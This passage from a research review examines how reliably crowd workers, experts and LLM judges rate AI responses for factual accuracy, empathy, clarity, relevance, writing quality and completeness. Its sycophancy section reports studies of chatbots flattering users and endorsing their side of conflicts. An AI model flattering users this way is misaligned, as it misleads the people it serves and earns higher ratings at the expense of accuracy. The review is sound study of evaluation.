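| One minor factual error | 1074 | 52% | 1137 | 54% |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 57% | 1138 | 53% |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 58% | 1024 | 69% |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 59% | 892 | 83% |
| Bad grammar | 1015 | 61% | 1108 | 58% |
| Correct but half as long | 970 | 67% | 1029 | 68% |

The crowd penalised several major factual errors about as much as bad grammar, and less than it penalised brevity. The crowd's ratings predict that a long answer with major errors should beat a short correct one 58% of the time, compared with 31% for the graduates' ratings. A score of 50% would mean no preference.

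The major errors were often absurd. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix, and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Anyone who reads this carefully can tell it is wrong, so ignorance can't be the main reason for the crowd's weak preference. Many workers were probably skimming. They could submit an answer after 20 seconds, and the Elo ratings computed from their choices all stayed fairly close to the starting value of 1000, as they would if many of the choices were ties or guesses. Their choices agreed with the graduates' only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa of 0.08).

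Wu and Aji had crowd workers judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, but this helped little with spotting errors. For accuracy, short correct answers received an Elo rating of 963, and short answers with several major errors received 955. At those ratings, a correct answer would be expected to beat one with major errors 51% of the time.

The graduates' results are more encouraging. They had no special training in the subjects but strongly preferred correct answers to those with major errors, so careful ordinary raters can notice blatant mistakes on everyday topics. The graduates did far worse when an answer contained a single minor error, usually an invented name or a wrong number. The correct answer's expected score against such an answer was only 54%. These figures are rough because some versions appeared in as few as 28 of the graduates' comparisons.

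Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024), in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, planted less absurd errors. They wrote four versions of an answer to each of ten questions. Two were correct, one with a source and one without. The other two contained false statements, and one of these had a source that was broken or didn't support the answer. Each of 96 crowd workers saw one version per question and rated its factual correctness on a four-point scale.

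The false statements had a statistically significant but negligible effect on perceived correctness (p = 0.014) and no significant effect on satisfaction. An invalid source didn't lower workers' confidence either, although they could open the link. Workers cared about correctness, since their satisfaction correlated at 0.63 with how correct they believed an answer to be, but they misjudged it.

Łajewska and colleagues describe their planted errors as easy to detect, which is debatable. One answer recommended the Penedès region of Spain to a hiker who likes Malbec wine. Malbec does not come from Penedès, but few American crowd workers would know that, and most workers in the study reported little familiarity with the topics. The effect of errors also varied by question, which suggests that workers noticed some and missed others.

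In a companion study, researchers varied whether answers covered several viewpoints or only one, and the ratings of 27 workers did track this difference, with small to medium effects. A reader can often tell from the text alone that an answer is one-sided, but not that the claim about Malbec is wrong.

### Medical, legal and programming answers

Readers usually know less about specialist subjects, so they have less to judge an answer by. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public's questions, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed 44% of the answers as low accuracy because most of the verdicts on each were "maybe" or "no". Then 96 laypeople rated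 a selection of answers without knowing who had written them.

| Source of the answer | Laypeople who called it valid | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Willingness to follow the advice, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

If all the low-accuracy answers were wrong, the laypeople's false positive rate was 87%. But a "maybe" from a physician doesn't make an answer false, so this figure somewhat overstates the problem.

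The physicians may also have been too harsh. Six other physicians who rated the answers without knowing their source found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3 and the doctors. Physicians from the original panel, who did know the source, rated GPT-3 significantly lower. Some answers may therefore have ended up in the low-accuracy group partly because the physicians knew a machine wrote them. The medical journal *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

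The doctors' own answers came last, perhaps because they were often badly written. One, about taping an athlete's fingers, contained misspellings and sentences that were hard to follow. Laypeople rated how well they understood the doctors' answers at 3.97 out of 5, compared with 4.58 and 4.48 for the two groups of GPT-3 answers. These raters may have treated clear writing as a sign of sound medicine.

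In law, the evidence measures people's willingness to act on advice, not their ability to judge its accuracy. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed people in the United Kingdom advice from a lawyer and from an LLM about problems in traffic, planning and property law. When participants didn't know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on the LLM's. A second experiment gave the same result.

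In a third experiment, people could tell the LLM's advice from the lawyer's more often than chance, so the preference doesn't depend on the two being indistinguishable. Nor is it necessarily a mistake, since the LLM's advice could have been as good as the lawyer's or better. The experiments do show that people will favour legal advice for reasons other than a lawyer's authority, much like the Reddit users who acted on AI advice because it reassured them.

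Programming is a stricter test because people can run the code. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh et al., 2023) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. The free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, gave incorrect information in 52% of its answers. The researchers then showed 12 programmers pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a person, and the programmers missed 39% of the incorrect answers.

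Ordinary raters would probably have missed more than these people did. These people knew how to program, so they were closer to experts than to ordinary raters. They could also search the web and read documentation, and every one of them tested code from at least one answer.

Running code doesn't reveal every error. Nearly all of ChatGPT's code was syntactically valid (a computer could read it), and its faults were more often in its logic or in how it used other software. Many answers also contained explanations that no test would check. Kabir and colleagues found that participants often missed errors when checking an answer required running it in a programming tool or reading long documentation. When asked why, 7 of the 12 mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and its thorough, readable answers.

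Still, the programmers identified 61% of the incorrect answers, and they gave the human answers an average of 4.41 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were incorrect, but that figure depends on how many of the ChatGPT answers they saw were incorrect, so it doesn't mean that errors made an answer more attractive.

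### Does knowing the subject help?

In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on familiar subjects. One participant detected errors partly by noticing when an answer was phrased in "a weird way". That method would have worked poorly on the authoritative-sounding responses in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, and current models seldom write awkwardly.

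Experiments give less support than expected to the belief that knowing a topic helps raters spot wrong answers. In Łajewska and colleagues' study, workers who were more familiar with a topic rated answers differently overall, but familiarity had no significant effect on how well they separated true answers from false ones. Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between programmers' expertise on a topic and whether they overlooked an incorrect answer, although half the participants blamed their own lack of expertise.

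I would be wrong to conclude from this that knowledge is useless.

The workers in Łajewska and colleagues' study rated their own familiarity with the topics, a weak measure of what they knew, and most knew little. Kabir and colleagues had only 12 participants, too few to detect anything but a large effect. A pharmacist would still be much more likely than most people to catch the grapefruit error.

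Knowledge does not seem to be enough unless raters make the effort to use it. The crowd workers who barely penalised ten cups of coffee a day surely knew better, and the graduates outperformed them without specialist training. A study that compares ordinary raters with experts may therefore be measuring differences in care, pay or available time as well as in knowledge.

### Newer models make rarer errors

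Most of these experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, which made obvious mistakes far more often than current ones do. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 30 medical questions posted on Reddit. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians gave each model 150 ratings, at most one of which flagged an invented fact.

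The physicians nevertheless gave ChatGPT the highest scores for accuracy, completeness and conveying the right degree of urgency, and the lowest for potential harm. The laypeople scored all three models about equally on how easy the answers were to understand and act on, and on how trustworthy they seemed. They weren't asked about accuracy, so their similar scores don't prove that they would have missed the differences the physicians saw.

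Laypeople trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them as more accurate, which suggests that they picked up some real signs of quality. But they found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. The study had only ten laypeople, with an average age of about 25, so it can't settle which pattern is more typical.

As errors become rarer, the usefulness of a given level of rater skill also changes. Suppose that raters accept 95% of correct responses and 87% of wrong ones, as the laypeople in Shekar and colleagues' study did if every low-accuracy answer was wrong. The table shows how well these raters would judge responses as models improve.

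| Share of responses that are wrong | How often the raters are right | How often someone who accepts everything is right | Share of rejected responses that are really wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 59% | 56% | 67% |
| 20% | 79% | 80% | 39% |
| 5% | 91% | 95% | 12% |

The raters' accuracy rises from 59% to 91% although their skill stays the same. In the last row, a person who accepted every response unread would be right more often than the raters, and seven out of eight responses the raters reject are correct. A developer who looked only at accuracy would think the raters had become much better at finding errors.

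The table probably overstates how well raters catch errors, because it assumes that the remaining errors are as easy to spot as the old ones. If better models mostly stop making obvious mistakes, raters will accept an even larger share of those that remain.

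## Is tone easy to judge?

If ordinary raters judge best what they can see in the text, they should be good at judging tone. The most detailed test of this covers one part of tone, empathy. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how experts, crowd workers and LLMs rated 200 text conversations in which one party described a personal problem and the other offered support. All the supporters were human. The conversations came from four collections, 50 from each, which have 21 questions in total.

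| Collection | Conversations | Questions | Crowd workers per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Chats between crowd workers about an emotional experience | 3 | 2 |
| EPITOME | Posts and replies from mental health forums on Reddit | 3 | 1, with up to an hour of training |
| Perceived Empathy | A spoken account of a personal difficulty and a written reply | 9 | 2 to 4 |
| Lend an Ear | Four-minute chats about trouble at work, with an LLM playing the person in trouble | 6 | 2 to 11 |

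Three of the researchers served as the experts: two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. The median weighted kappa between pairs of experts was 0.58. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main LLM judge, and the experts it was 0.60. Between the crowd and the experts it was only 0.33. (The preprint's discussion gives the crowd's figure as 0.20, but the 21 values it lists have a median of 0.33.)

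The LLM's small lead over the experts means little. Kumar and colleagues compared each expert with another single expert, but compared the LLM with the median of all three experts' ratings, which is steadier than one person's. The LLM also had written guidance on empathic communication and three scored examples from each collection. The crowd's low figure is harder to dismiss, because they compared the crowd with the median too.

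### Generous raters

Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Three of the questions ask about faults, such as dismissing someone's feelings, so a higher rating on those is less favorable. Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowd workers gave supporters credit for meaning well, while the experts judged only what the supporters wrote.

In one Reddit exchange, a person posted about being alone. The reply acknowledged that this is difficult, mentioned that its writer had reconnected with an old friend, and asked, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The crowd worker gave the reply the top mark for exploring the person's experiences and feelings. All three experts gave it the middle mark because they found the question superficial and thought it sent the person elsewhere for support.

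The crowd worker also gave the top mark for communicating an understanding of the person's feelings, citing the sentence about the old friend even though that sentence is about the writer. The experts cited "Being alone is difficult", which at least restates what the person had said, but they called it a weak sign of understanding.

Generosity lowers kappa even when a crowd ranks conversations well. If two sets of ratings have the same spread, weighted kappa is

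κ = ρ / (1 + d²/2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets and d is the gap between their averages, in standard deviations. Suppose the crowd's ratings correlate with the experts' at 0.60. If the averages are equal, kappa is 0.60. If the crowd's average is 1.3 standard deviations higher, kappa falls to 0.33, the same as the real crowd's median.

The real crowd probably also ranked some conversations badly. But how much of the shortfall comes from generosity matters, because developers mostly collect choices between two responses, and a rater who is equally generous to both will still pick the better one.

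Ordinary raters are fairly good at telling which of two conversations shows better empathic communication when the difference is large. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) gave 150 raters pairs of conversations and asked them to make this choice. An LLM judge had scored each conversation from −12 to 12. When the two scores were one point apart, raters picked the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. This rose to 73% when the gap was five points and 93% when it was ten.

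A curve fitted to all the choices gives only 65% and 79% for the two larger gaps, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The choices were also checked against an LLM's scores rather than experts' scores. But when the researchers combined the choices into a ranking, it correlated at 0.85 with a ranking from the LLM's own pairwise choices.

Two current chatbots may seldom differ by ten points, so someone comparing their tone may often be unable to see the difference. In the same study, four LLMs, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, played the supporter in simulated conversations. Their replies scored highly but were much more alike than people's replies were.

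### Questions that leave a mark in the text

Some aspects of tone are easy to find in a reply, while others have to be inferred. Agreement differed greatly between the two kinds in a 2025 study by Kumar and colleagues. The experts' figures below are medians of the three pairs.

| What the rater decides | Experts with one another | LLM with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the reply offer practical advice or help? | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
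| Did it explore the person's experiences and feelings? | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Did it ask questions and encourage the person to say more? | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Did it give unsolicited advice? | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Did it express warmth or concern? | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Did it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Did it use paraphrase to show understanding? | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
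| Did it communicate an understanding of the person's feelings? | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Advice and questions are visible in the text. In one of the Lend an Ear chats, the supporter suggested ten minutes of yoga at home to someone who had complained of exhaustion. Two raters who disagree about whether the supporter gave advice can settle it by pointing to that sentence. They can't settle a disagreement about understanding this way, because they have to guess what the supporter had grasped and how the other person would take the words.

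Dismissal is hard to judge for the same reason. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats one person's bad experience as something everyone goes through. One of four crowd workers agreed. The others thought the remark validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or demonstrated understanding.

Among the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts judged dismissive, 48% had at least one crowd worker who thought the supporter had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. The comparison is slightly unfair to the crowd, because a conversation had up to eleven crowd raters but only three experts, and more raters means more chances of an odd verdict. But the LLM was almost as bad as the crowd at judging dismissal, so the difficulty isn't only due to careless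 crowd workers.

Visible markers also help experts more than they help crowd workers. Crowd workers reached a kappa of only 0.34 on whether a reply offered practical help, which is poor agreement on something a reader can point to. Generous scoring may partly explain this, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that crowd workers may have made less effort.

Warmth is the main exception. Crowd workers' ratings matched the experts' at 0.70, better than the experts matched one another. Warmth is also the question closest to what most people mean by a friendly tone, so the common belief that tone is easy to judge holds up here. Kumar and colleagues conclude that training crowd workers doesn't close the gap with experts, citing the same workers' lower agreement on whether a reply explored the person's feelings. That seems too sweeping, because the workers who judged warmth so well had received up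 to an hour of training. Each of these figures is rough, since each collection had only 50 conversations.

The experts sometimes agreed about qualities that left no obvious marker in the text. Their agreement was 0.66 on how much effort the writer had put into a reply, perhaps because they judged effort by length. They also agreed fairly well on whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated or affirmed, but their answers to those questions were nearly interchangeable. For eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, an expert's answers to the other questions predicted more than 90% of the variation. So the experts may also show a halo effect, and their agreement on eight questions may be agreement on little more than one.

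### Whose judgement is the standard?

So far the experts' ratings have been the standard, but the ratings of the people who received the replies could also reasonably be the standard. In the Perceived Empathy collection, the people who had described their problems rated the replies they received on six of the nine questions: how far the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. The crowd agreed with them more closely than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11.

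The wording of the questions favours ordinary raters over experts. Raters had to judge, for example, how far a reply would make its recipient feel understood, and the recipient is the authority on that. An expert who predicts that a reply won't comfort its reader is wrong if it does, even if the prediction rests on good theory.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the match between the recipients' and the crowd's ratings is artificial. Recipients mostly gave 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, perhaps because it feels ungracious to give a stranger's sympathy a low mark. The crowd also rated generously, so the ratings may match because both groups score high rather than because they agree on which replies help.

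The formula for kappa shows how much this objection could matter. Suppose the crowd's and the experts' ratings both correlate with the recipients' at 0.33. The crowd's kappa is 0.33 if their average rating equals the recipients', while the experts' kappa is 0.11 if their average is two standard deviations lower. Severe marking alone could therefore explain the experts' poor result.

Inflation can't explain the crowd's result, however, because kappa would be zero if the crowd's ratings had no correlation with the recipients', no matter how generous both groups were. The crowd could tell something about how the replies felt to recipients, and the experts may have been able to tell just as much but given lower marks. Comparing how each group ranked the replies, rather than the marks they gave, would show whether that was so. Even the crowd's kappa of 0.33 is modest, so neither the crowd nor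 the experts could tell very well how a particular stranger would feel.

Recipients' feelings also depend on who they think wrote the reply. Kumar and colleagues note in their 2026 study that people feel less heard when they think a reply came from an AI than when they attribute a comparable reply to a person. A developer who treats the recipient as the authority therefore has to accept that the same text can deserve different ratings depending on who the recipient thinks wrote it.

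Writers are poor judges of the tone of their own replies. In that study, 968 people practised offering support to an LLM that played someone in trouble. After 87% of the conversations, the supporters said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much". LLM judges rated only 9% as doing so effectively, and the supporters' self-ratings were almost unrelated to the judges' ratings.

The right standard depends on what the rating is for. The man with the grapefruit juice can say whether the reply felt sympathetic, and no expert can overrule him on that. An expert may still object to the reply because of how it is likely to affect him later. Matthew Groh, one of Kumar's co-authors, gives examples in Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026). A chatbot may avoid a hard truth by assuring someone that they did everything right, or it may treat a feeling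 of worthlessness as proof that the system is broken, and either reply could feel very supportive.

### Liking a reply and being served by it

Researchers call an AI sycophantic when it agrees with people or flatters them more than the facts justify. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how people rate sycophantic replies when they want advice about a quarrel.

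In one experiment, 804 people read a Reddit post about a conflict. Other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants imagined themselves as the poster and read an AI reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with those users. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

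| Effect of an AI that took the person's side | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

People preferred the AI that made them less willing to repair the relationship. Their ratings may accurately reflect what they liked. But people often seek advice to get an outside view of their own conduct, and a reply that only confirms their own view doesn't provide one, even though they rate it higher.

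The experiment with real conflicts doesn't prove that the sycophantic AI misled anyone. The researchers asked for ambiguous quarrels, and nobody established who was in the right. The AI that condemned people may have been wrong as often as the one that sided with them, and participants may have rated it lower for being unfair. The imagined conflicts could at least be checked against the verdict of Reddit users, although they had read only one side of the story.

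The version published in *Science* in 2026 had more than 2,400 participants and found the same preference, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026).

A fairer comparison would include an AI that doesn't take sides. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes one that presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The effect in the paper's title develops over time and concerns a person's interactions with other people, so a rating of a single reply could hardly capture it.

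In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed an "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, instructed two others to flatter mildly or heavily, and gave the fourth no instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct on 81.9% of questions, the version without instructions on 59.6%, and the heavy flatterer on 8.7%.

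Then 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. They rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the heavy flatterer 4.47. They were also less satisfied with the objective version than with any other. The heavy flatterer's ratings were not significantly better than the ordinary model's, perhaps because the ordinary model already agreed with users most of the time.

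The policy questions had no correct answer, so these people were not choosing falsehood over truth. They may have disliked the disagreement or the way the model expressed it, and Naveed and Fain can't tell which. In a second experiment, 198 other people revised emails with the model's feedback. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on a 5-point scale, and their final quality did not detectably differ between versions of the model. Flattery doesn't always do measurable harm, at least on a short and easy task.

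People might correct for flattery if they noticed it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants described the sycophantic AI as objective or fair about as often as the non-sycophantic one. Stanford University concludes from this that users couldn't tell when an AI was overly agreeable. That goes a little too far, because a person can notice that an AI agrees with them and still think it fair. The wording of the replies may also have disguised the flattery. For example, one user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed, and the model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

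Three further experiments suggest that people may even mistake disagreement for bias. Participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*).

Outsiders seem to notice flattery more. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had nearly 600 people across two studies read someone else's conversation with a chatbot and rate it on eight statements, such as whether it "showed excessive flattery". Readers gave higher sycophancy scores to chatbots instructed to flatter the user than to those told to challenge the user. The contrast was stark, so the result may not extend to subtler flattery, such as the reply about the girlfriend. Readers also tended to see the more sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic. Enthusiasm,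 which the scale counts as part of sycophancy, was associated with favourable opinions of the chatbot, while fawning was associated with unfavourable ones. Raters may therefore penalize the kind of gushing that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025, but still reward more restrained flattery.

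## Are clarity, relevance, completeness and usefulness easy to judge?

People know better than anyone else whether a reply felt warm or clear to them. But a reply can feel clear to someone who has misunderstood it, and a few questions about its content can reveal the mistake. Relevance, completeness and usefulness could also be judged by standards other than the rater's own impression.

| Dimension | What researchers could check a rating against |
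|---|---|
| Clarity | Readers' answers to questions about the text |
| Relevance | What the asker wanted or, for a summary, the important points of the source |
| Completeness | A list, drawn up beforehand, of what the response should contain |
| Usefulness | How well people do a task with the response |

### Clarity

In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT* (2025), 26% of patients felt confident that they understood the original reports, while 98% felt confident that they understood ChatGPT's summaries. With a gap that large, the summaries were almost certainly easier to follow, though confidence can rise more than understanding does.

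In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) measured both how well people understood a text and how confident and at ease they felt. They recruited 4,563 people to read difficult passages on medicine, law, finance and other subjects, and randomly assigned some to the originals and others to versions simplified by Google's Gemini. Readers of the simplified versions answered 48.2% of the five-option multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for readers of the originals. On scales from −2 to 2, the simplified text raised readers' confidence in their answers by 0.24 and their sense of ease by 0.33.

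Correct answers increased most for medical research articles, by 14.6 percentage points. Readers' confidence also rose significantly for biology and for literature and philosophy, where Guidroz and colleagues list no significant gain in correct answers. They conclude that confidence is not a good proxy for comprehension. Overall, though, confidence and correct answers rose together, so a developer who chose the version readers found easier would have chosen the one they understood better.

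That choice would have failed in another experiment. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, had 150 crowd workers without medical training read summaries of 50 biomedical abstracts. Each abstract had one summary written by people and six that GPT-4 wrote under different instructions. The workers rated GPT-4's summaries about as simple and coherent as the human ones, and GPT-4's summaries scored as easier to read on standard readability formulas. Yet workers answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human summaries. Guo and colleagues also write that people recalled more from the human summaries, but their results show no significant difference in recall.

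The ratings did contain some information. Among workers who passed checks on attention and speed, a simplicity rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a comprehension score about 0.04 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this link may arise because workers answered the questions before they rated simplicity, so those who struggled may have given the summary a lower rating. People who called themselves experts on a topic got the fewest questions right.

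*ReLay* (Chan, Han et al., 2026) compared expert-written summaries of medical reviews with summaries that an LLM tailored to each reader's questions. Fifty people without medical training read three of each. On average, they rated the tailored summaries higher on all nine quality dimensions and scored higher on comprehension after reading them (9.83 against 9.03). But the people who gave higher ratings did not understand more (no correlation between ratings and comprehension exceeded 0.08 in either direction), although a study this small could easily miss a modest correlation.

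These correlations compare different people, some of whom simply rate more generously than others. Preference data depend on something else: whether one person can tell which of two texts they understood better. Psychologists study this by asking readers to judge their understanding of several texts and then testing them. A common measure is gamma,

γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of texts that a reader's judgments and test scores put in the same order, and D is the number that they put in opposite orders. According to *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* (2026), average gammas cluster around 0.25 to 0.27. Leaving ties aside, a gamma of 0.27 means that readers correctly pick the text they understood better about 64% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

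Readers judge their own comprehension much better if they wait and then write down keywords from the text before judging. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* (2018) cites a gamma of about 0.70 for adults who did this, equivalent to correctly picking which of two texts they had understood better 85% of the time. Having to recall a text probably shows people how little of it they took in. Raters who score a response while it is still on the screen don't have to recall it, so they miss this check.

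A reader can understand a text perfectly and still be misinformed by it. The man with the grapefruit juice could pass any test on the reply's content, so he would be right to call it clear.

Raters agree poorly about coherence, the part of clarity that concerns how well a text fits together. For *Discourse Coherence in the Wild*, Lai and Tetreault (2018) collected 4,800 emails, forum posts and business reviews. Five untrained crowd workers and three experienced language annotators rated the coherence of each text as low, medium or high. The table gives their weighted kappas.

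| Texts | Untrained raters | Experienced annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on a Yahoo forum | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Emails from Hillary Clinton's office | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Emails from the energy company Enron | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The experienced annotators put more than a quarter of the texts in each collection in the lowest category, so the low kappa here can't be explained by nearly all ratings being high, as it can for coherence in HelpSteer2. Their advantage over the crowd may come as much from preparation as from experience, since they saw more examples and received feedback on practice ratings. Even so, they agreed only modestly. People wrote all of these texts, and current models rarely produce anything as disjointed as a hurried email, so raters of AI responses have subtler differences to judge.

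### Relevance

A summary is relevant if it contains the important points of its source, and judging this requires reading the source carefully. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of news summaries from 16 models released between 2017 and 2019. Three experts, who had written academic work on summarization, and five crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. One dimension, consistency, measured whether the summary's facts matched the article. The table shows the experts' average scores, followed by the crowd workers', for three summaries of a story about a palace guard who slipped.

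| Summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 |
| Contains a factual error and unclear pronouns | 2.7 / 3.2 | 2.0 / 3.4 | 4.7 / 3.4 | 3.7 / 4.0 |
| Accurate but repetitive | 3.3 / 3.0 | 5.0 / 3.2 | 1.7 / 2.8 | 4.3 / 3.2 |

The second summary said the incident was "caught on a manhole cover", apparently a garbled reference to a camera. The experts sharply cut its scores for coherence, consistency and relevance. The crowd's scores for coherence and consistency barely changed, and its relevance score rose.

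Fabbri and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, but the full data show the same problem. Across all the summaries, the crowd's average scores had a correlation close to zero with the experts'. The crowd's scores also varied in much the same way on every dimension, which the researchers suspect was a halo effect.

The crowd workers nevertheless agreed with one another more than the experts did at first (alpha of 0.49 versus 0.41). The experts reached 0.71 only after a second round, in which they reconsidered their most divergent scores and could see the others' scores. Their final agreement therefore overstates how closely three independent experts would match. Even then, they disagreed most about relevance and coherence. The experts are a better standard than the crowd for plain errors like the manhole cover, but their advantage is less clear when judging which points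 in an article matter most.

Crowd workers did better at rating answers to school homework questions. In *Supporting Answerers with Feedback in Social Q&A*, Frens, Walker and Hsieh (2018) took answers from Brainly, a site where students help one another, and had three crowd workers rate each on three criteria. An answer was appropriate if it was relevant, correct and complete, understandable if the asker could follow it, and generalizable if it would help with similar problems. On a sample of 50 answers, the crowd workers' ratings correlated at 0.62 with the researchers'.

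Most American adults know enough to judge many homework answers, which may explain why this crowd did better than Fabbri's. The correlation may also overstate how closely the two groups agreed if it pools the three criteria, because both groups gave lower marks for generalizability, which alone would raise it. The researchers also wrote the criteria, so their ratings were not an entirely independent standard.

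In interviews with Frens and colleagues, the people who had written the answers often didn't accept the crowd as a judge of their work. They said that what mattered was the asker's need, which an outsider couldn't know. A full explanation could be exactly right for one student and mostly irrelevant for another who typed the same question but wanted only the answer. Paid raters seldom write the prompts they judge, so they have to guess what the asker wanted, unlike chatbot users rating replies to their own questions.

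### Writing quality

Writing quality can't be checked against a correct answer, but trained and untrained readers can differ about it in a consistent direction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers with master's degrees in creative writing, and three AI models from 2024, to produce passages in the style of 50 celebrated authors. Then 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The AI passages came either from models given only instructions and examples or from a version of ChatGPT further trained on an author's complete works.

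The percentages below follow from the published odds ratios.

| Comparison | Trained writers who chose the AI passage | General readers who chose it | Kappa, trained writers | Kappa, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, instructions only | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Match to the author's style, instructions only | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Writing quality, further training | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
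| Match to the author's style, further training | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

When the model was given only instructions, a developer who trained it on general readers' choices of the better-written passage would have pushed it toward prose that trained writers disliked. Trained writers, unlike general readers, marked down passages that software could identify as AI-written, partly because those passages contained more clichés.

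The general readers were not necessarily wrong, and a publisher of popular fiction might reasonably care more about their taste. The trained readers had also written the human passages, and although none judged their own, they may have favored habits that writing programs teach. Matching an author's style is closer to a factual question, since raters can compare a passage with the author's books. General readers had no significant preference on style until further training of the AI models produced much closer imitations, and then they agreed with the trained readers. As with empathy, untrained raters seem able to detect large differences but not moderate ones.

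The general readers' low kappas also mean that one vote reveals little about a particular pair of passages. Their overall preference for AI prose was statistically clear only because the researchers collected thousands of judgments.

### Completeness

To notice a false statement, a rater has to doubt something on the page, but to notice an omission, they must already know or work out what should be there. Some LLM judges are much worse at noticing omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on 500 pairs of notes summarising medical consultations. One note in each pair was intact, and the other had a single flaw, either a missing fact or an added or altered one. The judges also received the consultation transcript, so they had everything they needed to find the flaw.

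Eight versions of an LLM judge scored the flawed note below the intact one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an addition or alteration, counting ties as half. For omissions, the range was only 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%. These judges answered without reasoning first. A judge from another model family did somewhat better, but it was also much worse at detecting omissions than other flaws. Fox and colleagues explain that asking whether anything is missing gives a model no text to check. Detection improved when the model listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the intact ones.

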